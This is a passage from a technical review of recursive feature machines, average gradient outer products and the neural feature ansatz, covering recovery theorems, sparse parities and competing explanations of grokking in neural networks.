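Pasternak's modified RFM, which builds on an unpublished method by Mallinar and Belkin, changes the labels before each fit. Let $K$ be the matrix of similarities between training examples and $y$ their labels. An ordinary RFM solves for coefficients that reproduce $y$. The K-inverse RFM replaces $y$ with $K^{d}y$, usually with $d = -1$, and solves

$$(K + \lambda I)\,\alpha = K^{-1}y ,$$

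where $\lambda$ sets the strength of ridge regularisation. Without that term, the new targets are exactly the coefficients that an ordinary kernel machine would have used.

If two examples have a similarity of 0.5 and labels of 1 and 0, their new targets are $4/3$ and $-2/3$. If both labels are 1, the targets are both $2/3$. The change exaggerates differences between similar examples and reduces what they have in common. That could be useful in modular arithmetic, where two different questions that share a digit have different answers (except in multiplication and division with zero), but the thesis does not test this explanation.

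The thesis attributes the improvement to sharing information between answers. But $K^{-1}$ acts on the labels for each answer separately, so the change cannot itself pass information between answers. Any sharing must still come from the AGOP, which also combines all the outputs in an ordinary RFM.

On noisy addition and multiplication, the K-inverse RFM closed an average of 64% of the gap between the ordinary RFM and networks. It beat the ordinary RFM by up to 39.3 percentage points and performed about as well as networks until 14% of the labels were wrong. When examples were drawn with replacement at equal weights, it beat the ordinary RFM by 53 points. With the remainder encodings, it beat both the RFM and the network in five of six comparisons.

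It is unclear how much of this comes from the labels, because the method also changes other things. It averages the AGOP over several rounds, giving more weight to rounds with low training loss, and it sets $\lambda$ to 0.01, a thousand times the value for the ordinary RFM. Stronger ridge regularisation is a standard remedy for noisy labels, since it stops a kernel machine from fitting every wrong label exactly. The thesis compares only the complete methods, without testing each change separately. For the remainder encodings it also uses a positive $d$, which blends the labels of similar examples instead of exaggerating their differences, so no single explanation of the label change covers all the results.

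### RFMs as models of networks

An RFM is a reasonable model of the features that a fully connected network learns from a clean table. The gaps between RFMs and networks make it a poor model of how many examples a network needs or how much noise it can tolerate. If an RFM fails on a new dataset, a network might still succeed.

The gaps do not refute the neural feature ansatz, which relates a network's weights to the network's own AGOP, not to an RFM's. An RFM computes its AGOP from a function that has already fitted nearly all the training labels, including the wrong ones. A network adjusts its features while it is still learning the labels, when its output may depend less on the wrong ones, so its AGOP could be much less noisy than the RFM's.

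To help settle this, one could measure the correlation between the NFM and the AGOP in networks trained on noisy labels, and the accuracy of a kernel machine that uses such a network's AGOP to re-weight its inputs. The thesis instead gives the kernel machine the outputs of the hidden units, which are squares of weighted sums and so provide more than any re-weighting of the inputs could. If the network's AGOP worked nearly as well as these outputs, the RFM's problem would be the function from which it computes its own AGOP. If it worked badly, the network's advantage would depend on something the AGOP does not capture.

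## When average gradients recover the relevant inputs: proofs and limits

An RFM's first fit on modular arithmetic gets almost every test question wrong, yet the next round can use only that fit's gradients. If the average gradient outer product (AGOP) explains the later success, the poor first fit must already contain usable information about the right features. Two papers from 2026 prove results about this information that at first seem to disagree. One proves that the AGOP of an inaccurate model can identify the relevant directions almost perfectly, while the other proves that almost all of the AGOP can lie in irrelevant directions.

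### Why a poor fit can have good gradients

Both papers study multi-index functions, $f(x) = h(Ux)$, which depend on the $d$ inputs only through $r$ linear combinations, given by the rows of $U$, with $r$ much smaller than $d$. These rows span the central subspace. If $h$ varies in all $r$ directions, the true function's AGOP identifies this subspace exactly. But in practice we have only a fitted function, which may be far from the true one.

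A fitted function can be wrong about the values and right about the directions. Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, use a target that depends on a single weighted sum of the inputs, $z = u^\top x$:

$$f(x) = z + \frac{z^4 - 6z^2 + 3}{\sqrt{24}} .$$

If $z$ is normally distributed, the two terms have equal variance and are uncorrelated. A model that has learned only the first term therefore explains only half the target's variance. But its gradient is $u$ everywhere, so its AGOP is $uu^\top$, which gives the relevant direction exactly.

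Kernel regression tends to fail in this way because it learns the low-degree parts of a polynomial first. With 100 inputs, there are 100 linear coefficients, 4,950 products of two different inputs and almost four million products of four. A thousand examples are plenty for learning the linear part but far too few for the products. An ordinary kernel machine needs on the order of $100^4$, or 100 million, examples to predict this target accurately.

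### Recovery before accurate prediction

Zhu and colleagues prove that the AGOP of a single kernel regression recovers the central subspace under these conditions:

- Each input is −1 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the others. The labels may contain Gaussian noise.
- The target is a polynomial whose degree and number of relevant directions stay fixed as $d$ grows.
- The number of examples is $n = d^{\,p+\delta}$, where $p$ is a whole number and $\delta$ is between 0 and 1.
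- The part of the target with degree $p$ or less already varies in all $r$ relevant directions.
- No single input carries too much of the central subspace.

Then, as $d$ grows, the largest angle between the true subspace and the span of the AGOP's top $r$ eigenvectors tends to zero. The model's predictions can stay poor, since its error approaches the variance of the parts of the target with degree above $p$. For the target above, $p = 1$ is enough, so the theorem applies to sample sizes such as $d^{1.5}$, or 1,000 samples for 100 inputs.

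The last condition limits the subspace's coherence,

$$\mu(U) = \frac{d}{r}\,\max_i \lVert U_{:,i}\rVert^2 ,$$

where $U_{:,i}$ is the column of $U$ for input $i$. Coherence is 1 when the subspace is spread evenly over the inputs and $d/r$ when it contains a single input's own direction. The theorem requires it to grow more slowly than $d^{1/2+\delta/4}$. That rules out features confined to a fixed number of inputs, such as a star that stays the same size while the images grow. The condition may not be necessary: experiments with directions that used only about four of 100 inputs suggest that recovery works more widely than the proof covers.

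Zhu and colleagues also prove that one RFM update stretches the relevant directions and leaves the others almost unchanged. They conjecture that the next fit behaves as if it had $d\sqrt{\eta}$ inputs, where $\eta$ is the small number added to the diagonal of the AGOP, but they do not prove that it predicts better. With $\delta = 1/2$ this is roughly $d^{7/8}$, so 100 inputs would act like 56, a modest gain. In their experiments with 100 inputs, the first fit often had a small angle and a large test error, and five rounds of re-weighting lowered both substantially.

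### When the relevant share vanishes

The less encouraging result comes from Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*. Neural low-degree filtering is a simplified model of how a network with tiny starting weights learns features, one layer at a time. Unlike an RFM, it does not fit a predictor first. It chooses directions straight from the labels, mainly by taking the top eigenvectors of

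$$\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n y_i\, x_i x_i^\top .$$

To compare it with RFMs, Dandi and colleagues analyse a purely quadratic target, such as $(z^2 - 1)/\sqrt2$, with Gaussian inputs and a fixed number of relevant directions. They fit this target with a kernel that contains only quadratic terms, using at most about $d^{\,2-\delta}$ examples for some fixed $\delta > 0$. They prove that the share of the AGOP's trace in the relevant subspace tends to zero as $d$ grows.

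A symmetric matrix $Q$ with $d(d+1)/2$ free entries determines the fitted function, whose AGOP is $2Q^2$. With fewer than about $d^2$ examples, each entry of $Q$ contains a little noise. The signal has a fixed size, and so many entries are noisy that noise makes up nearly all of the total.

The two theorems are consistent because they cover different sample sizes. A purely quadratic target has no linear part, so the theorem by Zhu and colleagues applies only with $p = 2$ and needs more than $d^2$ examples. The result on vanishing shares applies below $d^2$. With 100 inputs, the boundary is 10,000 examples, but this figure is only a rough guide because the theorems concern the limit of large $d$.

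They also measure different things. Suppose an AGOP has an eigenvalue of 10 in the one relevant direction and 1 in each of 999 others. The relevant share of the trace is 10/1,009, or about 1%, but the top eigenvector is exactly the relevant direction. Neural low-degree filtering uses this difference by keeping only the top few eigenvectors. It starts from nearly the same noisy quadratic coefficients as the kernel fit, and provably recovers the subspace once $n$ is large compared with $d \log d$. Squaring a matrix does not change its eigenvectors, so the top eigenvectors of the AGOP might work too, but the bounds in the proof are too loose to settle this.

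An RFM keeps the whole matrix, so the noise matters more to it. But a small share for the relevant subspace can still be an improvement, because an RFM starts from the identity matrix, where that share is only $r/d$. With 1,000 inputs, one relevant direction and 10,000 examples, the main term in the proof gives a share of about 2%, compared with 0.1% in the identity. The theorem doesn't establish whether further rounds could build on such a gain, since it covers only one fit and averages the gradients over fresh inputs instead of the training examples.

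Dandi and colleagues expect a larger gap for targets built in layers. With $\sqrt d$ quadratic hidden features, their method needs somewhat more than $d^{2.5}$ examples, while they expect a multi-layer RFM to need about $d^4$. For $d = 100$ inputs, $d^{2.5}$ is 100,000 and $d^4$ is 100 million. They prove that the kernel's predictions fail with fewer than $d^4$ examples, but they don't prove that the repeated AGOP updates fail.

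### Sparse parities

Sparse parities are a convenient test because the relevant inputs are known in advance. Every input is −1 or 1, and the label depends on the sign of the product of a few of them. For $x_1x_2x_3x_4$, the AGOP over all possible inputs has 1s on the diagonal for the four relevant inputs and zeros everywhere else. Knowing any three inputs gives no information about the label, so a network has no simpler part to learn first.

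*The Features at Convergence Theorem* reports experiments with 50 inputs and a Gaussian kernel. After five rounds, RFMs had learned the task and their matrices were concentrated on the relevant inputs:

| Relevant inputs | Training examples | Possible products of that many inputs | $50^k$ for $k$ relevant inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 1,225 | 2,500 |
| 3 | 5,000 | 19,600 | 125,000 |
| 4 | 50,000 | 230,300 | 6,250,000 |

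RFMs succeeded at these sample sizes, though smaller ones might also be enough. Each is well below $50^k$, the point above which the recovery theorem would apply if it covered sparse parities. It excludes them because their relevant directions are single inputs, which makes their coherence as high as possible. RFMs therefore do better here than the proof guarantees.

The two-input case also shows that 50 inputs are far from the limit in which the relevant share vanishes. If a kernel that used only products of pairs of inputs fitted the 500 examples exactly, about 40% of the AGOP's trace would fall on the two relevant inputs. The share for the identity matrix is 4%, so re-weighting would have a large difference to amplify.

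With four relevant inputs and only 25,000 examples, learning was abrupt, much as it is when neural networks learn parities. The published curve comes from an RFM that updates its matrix with FACT, the exact formula for trained weights, instead of the AGOP. The two versions learned very similar matrices in the other parity experiments, so an AGOP version might well learn abruptly too, but this result is not direct evidence that it does. The FACT version also became unstable if it ran past convergence, so it had to be stopped early.

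Parities expose an ambiguity as well. The product of four inputs depends only on their sum $s$, because it is positive when $s$ is −4, 0 or 4 and negative when $s$ is −2 or 2. On every possible input,

$$x_1x_2x_3x_4 = \frac{s^4}{24} - \frac{2s^2}{3} + 1 .$$

The left-hand side uses four directions equally, while the right-hand side uses only one, so its AGOP has one non-zero eigenvalue. The two sides are equal at every data point and differ only in between. The number of "relevant" directions therefore depends on how a model interpolates between its examples.

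### Low-rank tables and modular arithmetic

Mallinar and colleagues cite another guarantee, a proof by Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Drusvyatskiy that linear RFMs can recover low-rank matrices from partial information. In a rank-1 table, for example, every row is a multiple of the same row. Suppose we know three entries of such a table and want the fourth:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & t \end{pmatrix}.$$

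The second row must be three times the first, so $t$ should be 6. An ordinary minimum-norm fit puts 0 there, because nothing connects the two columns. Now let $M = W^\top W$ describe the similarity between columns, and predict the missing entry from its neighbour as a kernel machine would:

$$t_{\text{new}} = 3 \times \frac{M_{12}}{M_{11}} = 3 \times \frac{2 + 3t}{10} = 0.6 + 0.9t .$$

Starting from 0, the value rises to 0.6, 1.14 and 1.63 in successive rounds and converges to 6, with each round removing a tenth of the remaining error. The full AGOP left ordinary linear regression unchanged, but it helps here because the rows have different gaps, so the first row provides information about the second.

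Modular arithmetic is also a table with missing entries, and it too has a solution that uses few directions. In principle, a single clock from the Fourier multiplication algorithm is enough. A digit's position on the clock has two coordinates, each a weighted sum of the one-hot inputs, so two digits take four sums. Mallinar and colleagues write this solution as a function whose AGOP has rank 4, and do the same for multiplication after sorting the digits by discrete logarithm. This construction doesn't establish that grokking consists of finding these four directions.

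But neither RFMs nor networks find them. Mallinar and colleagues report that both learn an AGOP of full rank, which is 122 for modulus 61, as expected from generic circulant features. A circulant block can combine clocks running at 30 different speeds, with two coordinates per clock for each digit. That makes 120 directions, and a constant for each digit adds the other two.

A likely reason is that the four-direction solution is very steep. On a single clock with 61 positions, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score $\cos(2\pi/61)$, or about 0.995, so the final step has to turn a tiny difference into a clear decision. Kernel machines are biased towards functions with a small norm, which are generally smoother, and combining many clocks can make the difference much larger. Mallinar and colleagues point to a similar result for parity functions, where an earlier analysis found that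 the minimum-norm solutions all use several directions even though one is enough.

The recovery theorem therefore does not cover the best-studied case of grokking. It assumes a small, fixed number of relevant directions. For a model that uses all 122, the central subspace would be the whole input space, so the theorem's conclusion would be trivial. An RFM instead has to learn the pattern of stripes inside the matrix. No theorem shows that a first fit to part of the table contains a trace of that pattern. The evidence for this is experimental, mainly the finding that making half-formed stripes regular let a kernel machine generalise in earlier rounds.

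### A matching AGOP and a good fit

Matching the target's AGOP is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to be accurate. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* gives a short counterexample for each direction.

A model can match the target's AGOP and still make wrong predictions. For example, $f^*(x) + 1000$ has the same gradients as the target $f^*(x)$, and so the same AGOP, but every prediction is wrong by 1,000. This example is a slightly weak warning about trained models, since any model that fits its training labels would have the right constant. A stronger example is the pair $x_1x_2$ and $\tfrac12(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$ on the four points where both inputs are −1 or 1. Both functions have the identity matrix as their AGOP. The first is a parity and the second equals 1 at all four points, so the second gets half the labels wrong, and adding a constant would not make it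 match.

The example against necessity uses the target

$$f_n^*(x) = \frac1n \cos(n^2 x_1) + x_2 ,$$

where $n$ sets the speed of a small ripple and is not the number of examples. Compare it with the model $f(x) = x_2$. The two never differ by more than $1/n$. But the target's derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $-n\sin(n^2x_1)$, and if $x_1$ is uniformly distributed between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, independently of $x_2$, its square averages $n^2/2$. For $n = 10$ the two AGOPs are

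$$\begin{pmatrix} 50 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Their cosine similarity is only 0.02, although the predictions are never off by more than 0.1. As $n$ increases, the similarity decreases even though the predictions become more accurate.

Few real targets have such ripples, but fitted models can. If we swap the roles, so that the target is $x_2$ and the model has the ripple, the model is accurate but its AGOP is concentrated almost entirely on an irrelevant input. An exact fit to slightly noisy labels could behave a little like this, because the function has to bend sharply to pass through nearby points with different labels. Accurate predictions are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the next round of an RFM to amplify the right inputs.

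Modular arithmetic has no single target AGOP, because the task defines answers only for one-hot inputs and gradients depend on the values in between. Mallinar and colleagues therefore measured AGOP alignment against the AGOP at the end of the same run.

### Same function, different hidden units

Networks that compute the same function have the same AGOP, even if their hidden units differ. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues, 2026) studies this in one of the simplest cases, a two-layer ReLU network learning a linear function.

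Writing $[z]_+$ for a ReLU, we have $[z]_+ - [-z]_+ = z$, so a pair of opposite units computes a linear function. Now take the target $2x_1$, with two inputs. One network uses two copies of the obvious pair:

$$2[x_1]_+ - 2[-x_1]_+ .$$

Another also has four units, but none of them responds to $x_1$ alone:

$$[x_1 + x_2]_+ - [-x_1 - x_2]_+ + [x_1 - x_2]_+ - [-x_1 + x_2]_+ = 2x_1 .$$

The contributions from $x_2$ cancel. Both networks are exactly right on every input, and both have the same AGOP. Their neural feature matrices (NFMs) are different:

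| Network | NFM | AGOP |
|---|---|---|
| Units along $x_1$ only | $\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$ |
| Units along the diagonals | $\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$ |

The first network satisfies the neural feature ansatz and the second violates it. Tsikouras and colleagues prove that with two hidden units, both must lie along the target direction for the network to fit exactly. With four or more, there are infinitely many other exact fits, and the units can point at almost any angle. Plain gradient descent would never leave any of these solutions, because each has zero error on every input.

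So something other than the error must decide which solution a network reaches. The theorem shows that with Gaussian inputs and small enough starting weights, stochastic gradient descent brings every hidden unit close to the target direction or its opposite, even without weight decay. Early in training the network's output is close to zero, so its error is roughly the label. Averaged over the data, the updates therefore pull each unit towards the target direction or its opposite, depending on the sign of its output weight. The strength of this pull doesn't depend on the unit's current direction. In a run with 1,000 hidden units, all were within 0.05 radians of their final direction by step 3,540, apart from small fluctuations, but the error didn't fall below one millionth until step 6,440.

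The selected solutions also have the smallest sum of squared weights. In the example above, this sum across both layers is 8 for the network aligned with $x_1$ and 12 for the other, so weight decay would also favour the aligned network. Small starting weights and weight decay therefore both lead to a network that satisfies the ansatz, and neither explanation needs the AGOP as a cause. The proof covers only linear targets, and Tsikouras and colleagues leave open what happens with larger starting weights and richer targets.

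## Rival explanations of grokking

In recursive feature machines (RFMs), a gradual change in features can cause a sudden rise in test accuracy. This doesn't explain why that change takes a neural network thousands of steps after it has fitted its training data. Most rival explanations start from this delay. Some are compatible with the explanation based on the average gradient outer product (AGOP), because they explain when a network's features change but not which features it learns.

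### From lazy to rich training

*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a grokking network starts in lazy training and ends in rich training. The network first fits the training data with its initial features, which act as a fixed kernel. If that kernel is poorly suited to the task, the network generalises only after its features change.

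Their main experiment trains the hidden weights $w_i$ of a network with $N$ hidden units on a quadratic target:

$$f(x) = \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(w_i^\top x + \frac{\epsilon}{2}(w_i^\top x)^2\right), \qquad y = \frac12(\beta^\top x)^2 .$$

The input consists of $D$ independent Gaussian numbers, each with variance $1/D$. The constant $\alpha$ controls laziness. When it is large, tiny changes in the weights are enough to fit the labels, so the features barely change. The constant $\epsilon$ controls how well the starting kernel suits the target. That kernel has an eigenvalue of $1/D$ for linear functions and $2\epsilon/D^2$ for quadratic ones, and a fixed kernel learns functions with larger eigenvalues faster. With $D = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, it learns linear functions 100 times as fast as quadratic ones.

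The target has no linear part, so the network first fits linear patterns that exist only by chance in the training examples, and its test error rises. Later the hidden weights line up with $\beta$ and the test error falls. This happens under plain gradient descent without weight decay, and the weights grow during training.

Raising $\alpha$ lengthened the delay and lowering it removed the delay. In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues kept random inputs but replaced the labels with eigenvectors of the starting kernel. The network generalised at once with the top eigenvector, grokked with the 70th, and never generalised with the 100th. This is good evidence that a mismatch between the task and the starting features can cause grokking.

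The neural feature ansatz also holds in this model, but for a reason that has nothing to do with the delay. Let $M$ be the average of $w_iw_i^\top$, which is the neural feature matrix (NFM) divided by $N$, and let $\bar w$ be the average of the $w_i$. The gradient of $f$ is $\alpha\bar w + \alpha\epsilon Mx$, so averaging over the whole input distribution gives

$$\text{AGOP} = \alpha^2\,\bar w\bar w^\top + \frac{\alpha^2\epsilon^2}{D}\,M^2 .$$

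When $\bar w = 0$, the NFM is exactly proportional to the square root of the AGOP, whatever $M$ is. This proportionality holds for a wide network before training, when $M$ is the identity, and for a network that has learned the target, so the ansatz can't explain why $M$ takes so long to change, but laziness can.

The evidence from transformers is weaker. Kumar and colleagues made grokking disappear in a one-layer transformer by changing $\alpha$ alone. Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, object that this kind of sweep also changes the learning rate, setting it to a constant divided by $\alpha^2$. This rule is right for squared loss and plain gradient descent, but the transformer used AdamW, an optimiser that already corrects for the size of the gradient. At $\alpha = 0.15$, where grokking vanished, the rule would multiply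 the learning rate by about 44. It would also strengthen weight decay in common software, which multiplies weight decay by the learning rate.

When Singh and colleagues held the learning rate fixed, the trend reversed and a larger $\alpha$ led to earlier generalisation. The transformer's features also changed throughout training, with no obvious lazy phase. Their results cover only modular addition with adaptive optimisers, so they don't apply to the polynomial experiment.

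### Small weights and large margins

In 2023 Varma and co-authors proposed that networks contain competing circuits. A memorising circuit forms quickly, while a generalising circuit forms slowly but is more efficient, meaning that it produces equally confident answers with smaller weights. Weight decay therefore gradually shifts the network from the memorising circuit to the generalising one.

This suggests a simple estimate of the delay. With learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\lambda$, decay alone shrinks the squared size of the weights roughly as $e^{-2\eta\lambda t}$. Going from a memorising solution with squared size $A$ to a generalising one with squared size $B$ then takes about

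$$t = \frac{\log(A/B)}{2\eta\lambda}$$

steps. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) derives upper and lower bounds of this form and tests them in 293 runs on modular arithmetic and sparse parities. The delay was close to inversely proportional to weight decay ($R^2 = 0.97$) and to the learning rate ($R^2 = 0.92$).

However, shrinking weights can't be necessary for grokking, since the weights grew in the polynomial experiment. Kumar and colleagues found the same on addition modulo 23, as did *When Data Falls Short* (2025) in modular arithmetic runs, all without weight decay. The penalty doesn't have to be on squared weights either. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025), a network penalised for the absolute size of its weights learned modular addition while their squared size increased. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*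 used a control matched for weight norm and concluded that a change in the network's representations, not in the norm, comes just before generalisation.

Researchers still disagree about whether the weight norm plays a causal role in grokking. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) calls the earlier evidence for a critical weight norm purely observational, but argues that the norm helps trigger the transition. A defensible version of the weight-size account is that some measure of complexity favours the generalising solution, and which measure matters depends on how the network is trained.

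In the margin-maximisation account, training favours the solution with the largest margin relative to the size of its weights. Under cross-entropy loss, a network that already classifies every example correctly can always lower its loss by becoming more confident. Its weights can therefore grow while its margin relative to their size improves, so growing weights alone don't refute this account. Growing weights are harder to reconcile with it in the polynomial experiment, which used squared loss.

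*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) summarises a proof by Lyu and co-authors that large starting weights and weak weight decay can make a network follow a kernel solution first and a smallest-norm or largest-margin solution later. Mohamadi and co-authors explained why the kernel solution does badly on modular addition. Permuting the digits does not change the starting kernel, so it needs many more examples than a network that learns features under a limit on its weights. The margin account thus also includes a lazy phase, and it adds a reason for the later solution. Mallinar and colleagues call this direction promising but say that nobody has worked out its general principles.

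### The error that weight decay leaves behind

Gradient descent can change features only while some training error remains, so another role of weight decay may be to stop the error from reaching zero.

Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, work this out for networks in which doubling all the weights multiplies the output by a fixed factor. In a two-layer ReLU network without offsets, that factor is four. If the kernel stays fixed during the first fit, the fraction of a target component that remains as error is

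$$\frac{2\lambda}{\Lambda + 2\lambda},$$

where $\Lambda$ is the kernel's eigenvalue for that component and $\lambda$ is a suitably scaled weight decay. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a component with eigenvalue 2 keeps about 1% of its error, while one with eigenvalue 0.02 keeps 50%. The largest relative errors are therefore in the components that the starting features represent worst, and these errors continue to change the features.

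In a network trained on addition modulo 97, the kernel's periodic structure strengthened between updates 3,000 and 20,000, with much of that change coming after training accuracy had levelled off. The theory doesn't fully predict this growth, because it assumes that correcting the output in a useful direction also strengthens the kernel in that direction. On a grid of 7,560 settings for addition modulo 23, the time to generalise was inversely proportional to the learning rate times the weight decay, as predicted. But linear models with fixed features follow the same rule, as Pracher and colleagues point out, so we can't tell from the timing alone that a network grokked by learning features.

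Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, gives a more detailed account of what happens to the hidden units. His framework, Li2, divides the training of a two-layer network into three stages:

1. The output layer fits the labels using random hidden features. The gradient reaching the hidden layer is mostly noise at first.
2. Once the output layer has fitted the labels, weight decay leaves an error that carries information about them. Each hidden unit then learns a feature independently.
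3. The hidden units begin to affect one another, and the gradient shifts towards features that are still missing.

In the second stage, a hidden unit with weights $w$ climbs the function

$$\mathcal E(w) = \tfrac12\,\lVert \tilde Y^\top \sigma(Xw)\rVert^2 ,$$

where $X$ holds the inputs, $\sigma$ is the unit's activation function and $\tilde Y$ holds the labels with their mean removed. A unit scores highly if its outputs correlate strongly with the labels. For modular addition with squared activations and the complete table, Tian proves that every peak of this function is a wave of a single frequency (for an odd modulus). These are the clocks of the Fourier multiplication algorithm. The proof explains which features emerge without using the AGOP.

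In 15 runs on addition modulo 71, networks trained on 40% of the addition table grokked with a weight decay of 0.0002 and didn't grok without it. Tian also predicted that starting the output layer at zero would remove the initial noise and let features develop sooner, and it did. In deeper networks with little data, starting at zero sometimes shortened learning from 1,000 epochs to 100.

The failure without weight decay seems to conflict with the polynomial experiment. A likely explanation is that the lazy fit in that experiment was imperfect and left enough error to change the features anyway. An RFM doesn't need leftover error, because it computes its next matrix from a function that fits the training data exactly. It therefore skips the process that explains the delay in these two theories.

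### Slow directions in gradient descent

A model can also grok without learning any features. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob, 2026) attributes the delay in generalization to gradient descent moving much faster in some directions than in others.

They illustrate this with a linear classifier that has two inputs. The label is the sign of the first input, and the second is irrelevant and has a tiny variance $\varepsilon$. The training points lie well away from the true boundary, so a tilted boundary can classify them perfectly, but it misclassifies the test points. To straighten the boundary, gradient descent has to remove the starting weight on the second input, but each step only multiplies that weight by $1 - \eta\varepsilon$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, halving it takes about 6,900 steps, while the weight on the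 first input covers half the distance to its final value in fewer than seven.

Their method, egalitarian gradient descent, keeps the directions in each layer's gradient matrix $G$ but makes all its singular values equal:

$$\tilde G = (GG^\top)^{-1/2}\,G .$$

On addition and multiplication modulo 79, 97 and 127, networks trained this way generalised after a few epochs, whereas ordinary training stalled for much longer. Even dividing each column of the gradient by its length helped.

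Equalising the speeds also changes the overall size of each update, which may itself affect grokking. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) argues that grokking depends on the size of the updates relative to the weights. A step of fixed length turns a short weight vector further than a long one, so weight decay and a higher learning rate would have similar effects. In the paper's experiments, periodically rescaling the weights to their original norm gave fast generalisation across random starts.

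Egalitarian gradient descent could also test the AGOP explanation. In *Feature learning as alignment*, the NFM and AGOP come to match because ordinary updates are largest in hidden directions that already influence the output. Equalising the singular values removes much of that advantage. If networks trained this way grok but their NFM and AGOP no longer match, grokking doesn't require the ansatz.

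### The argument from recursive feature machines

Mallinar and colleagues argue that their kernel experiments rule out several of these accounts as general explanations. Their argument has four premises:

1. RFMs grok modular arithmetic.
2. RFMs have no trained network weights and don't use gradient descent.
3. Their features improve gradually from the start, without a switch from a lazy phase to a rich one.
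4. A general explanation of grokking has to cover RFMs too, so it "cannot depend on mechanisms that are specific to neural networks".

Some researchers conclude that weight size, circuit efficiency and the choice of optimiser can't explain what they observed, and that a two-phase transition can't be the general explanation of grokking.

The weakest part of the argument is its demand for a single explanation, which would also rule out feature learning. The linear classifier with a slow direction groks with fixed features. Pracher and colleagues also cite a proof by Xu and co-authors that ridge regression trained by gradient descent with weight decay can grok. These linear models would therefore rule out the AGOP as the explanation if one counterexample is enough to rule out weight size.

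Grokking is better understood as a pattern in the training and test accuracy curves that can have several causes. RFMs produce this pattern without trained network weights, but that doesn't settle how much weight size matters in networks. In one of Mallinar and colleagues' own experiments, networks generalised poorly until the researchers added weight decay or an AGOP penalty.

The claim that RFMs have no lazy phase is also debatable. The first round uses plain distance, so it is exactly a fixed-kernel fit, and the features change afterwards. A defender of the lazy-to-rich account could therefore call an RFM an extreme example of it. But the fixed-kernel fit lasts only one round, while test accuracy on arithmetic modulo 61 stayed near zero for about eight, so the features were already changing during most of the flat period.

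This is a problem for any theory in which test accuracy rises as soon as features start to change. Pracher and colleagues avoid it by adding a threshold. The output for the right answer can grow steadily, but accuracy changes only when that output exceeds the largest output for a wrong answer. That would explain flat accuracy in an RFM, but not the flat test loss on the correct output, which should have fallen as that output grew.

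Mallinar and colleagues also report little sign of a lazy phase in their networks, although they acknowledge that circulant structure appeared late for addition and subtraction. They used standard starting weights and a weight decay of 1.0, and didn't try to make the networks lazy. Their result is evidence that networks can grok without a long lazy phase, but it doesn't contradict the experiments in which Kumar and colleagues created one on purpose.

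### A norm penalty inside the kernel machine

An RFM has no trained network weights, but something in it can still act like a penalty on them. If we write the RFM's matrix as $M = W^\top W$, the kernel compares $Wx$ with $Wz$, so $W$ acts like a network's first layer. The squared norm of $W$ is the trace of $M$.

Proposition 5.1 of *The Features at Convergence Theorem* shows that when the kernel depends on the inputs only through $x^\top Mz$, the AGOP and FACT updates differ only in how they weight pairs of training examples. FACT describes stationary points of the loss plus a penalty on $\lVert W\rVert_F^2$, so if the two weightings are nearly proportional, the AGOP update is also an approximate way to minimise that penalised loss.

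Although the loss is always zero in Mallinar and colleagues' RFMs, the kernel machine still chooses the exact fit with the smallest norm, and that norm depends on $M$. The quantity to minimise becomes

$$\sum_{i,j}(\alpha_i^\top\alpha_j)\,K_M(x_i,x_j) \;+\; \operatorname{tr} M ,$$

where the first term is the squared norm of the fitted function. Differentiating with respect to $W$ confirms that the stationary points of this sum are fixed points of the averaged FACT update.

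For the quadratic kernel, one training example $x = (1, 0)$ with label 1, and a diagonal $M$ with entries $a$ and $b$, the first term is $1/a^2$, so the sum is $1/a^2 + a + b$. It is smallest when $b = 0$ and $a$ is about 1.26. The square root of the AGOP gives $b = 0$ and $a = 2$. Both methods discard the unused input, and their matrices differ only in scale.

On modular arithmetic, the two weightings were nearly proportional ($R^2 = 0.987$) in the last round of a FACT run, but this doesn't show that they agree in an AGOP run or during the flat rounds. The proposition also doesn't cover the Gaussian kernel, and RFMs grok with that kernel too. Measuring the sum above in every round of an AGOP run would be a better test. If it fell steadily while test accuracy stayed flat, the weight-size account would have a counterpart in RFMs.

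### Where the predictions differ

The accounts make different predictions about when features change, what happens without weight decay, and how wrong labels affect learning. The entries for wrong labels are inferences from each mechanism:

| Account | Feature change | No weight decay | Wrong training labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy to rich | Small at first, large later | Can grok if the first fit leaves some error | No clear prediction |
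| Circuit efficiency | Generalising circuit grows while the memorising one fades | No grokking unless something else favours small weights | Memorising them takes extra weights, so strong decay removes them |
| Li2 | Begins in earnest after the output layer fits | No grokking, or a long delay | Useful peaks get lower, so learning needs more examples |
| Unequal speeds | Not required | Can grok | Equalising speeds may also speed up memorising them |
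| AGOP re-weighting | Gradual from the first fit | No direct prediction | An exact fit to them makes the AGOP noisier |

The evidence on timing is mixed because researchers measure different things. Kernel structure, striped features and the rank of a representation can change at different times, and the starting weights affect all of them. A fair comparison would use one set of networks, vary only how lazily they train, and record each measure from the first training step.

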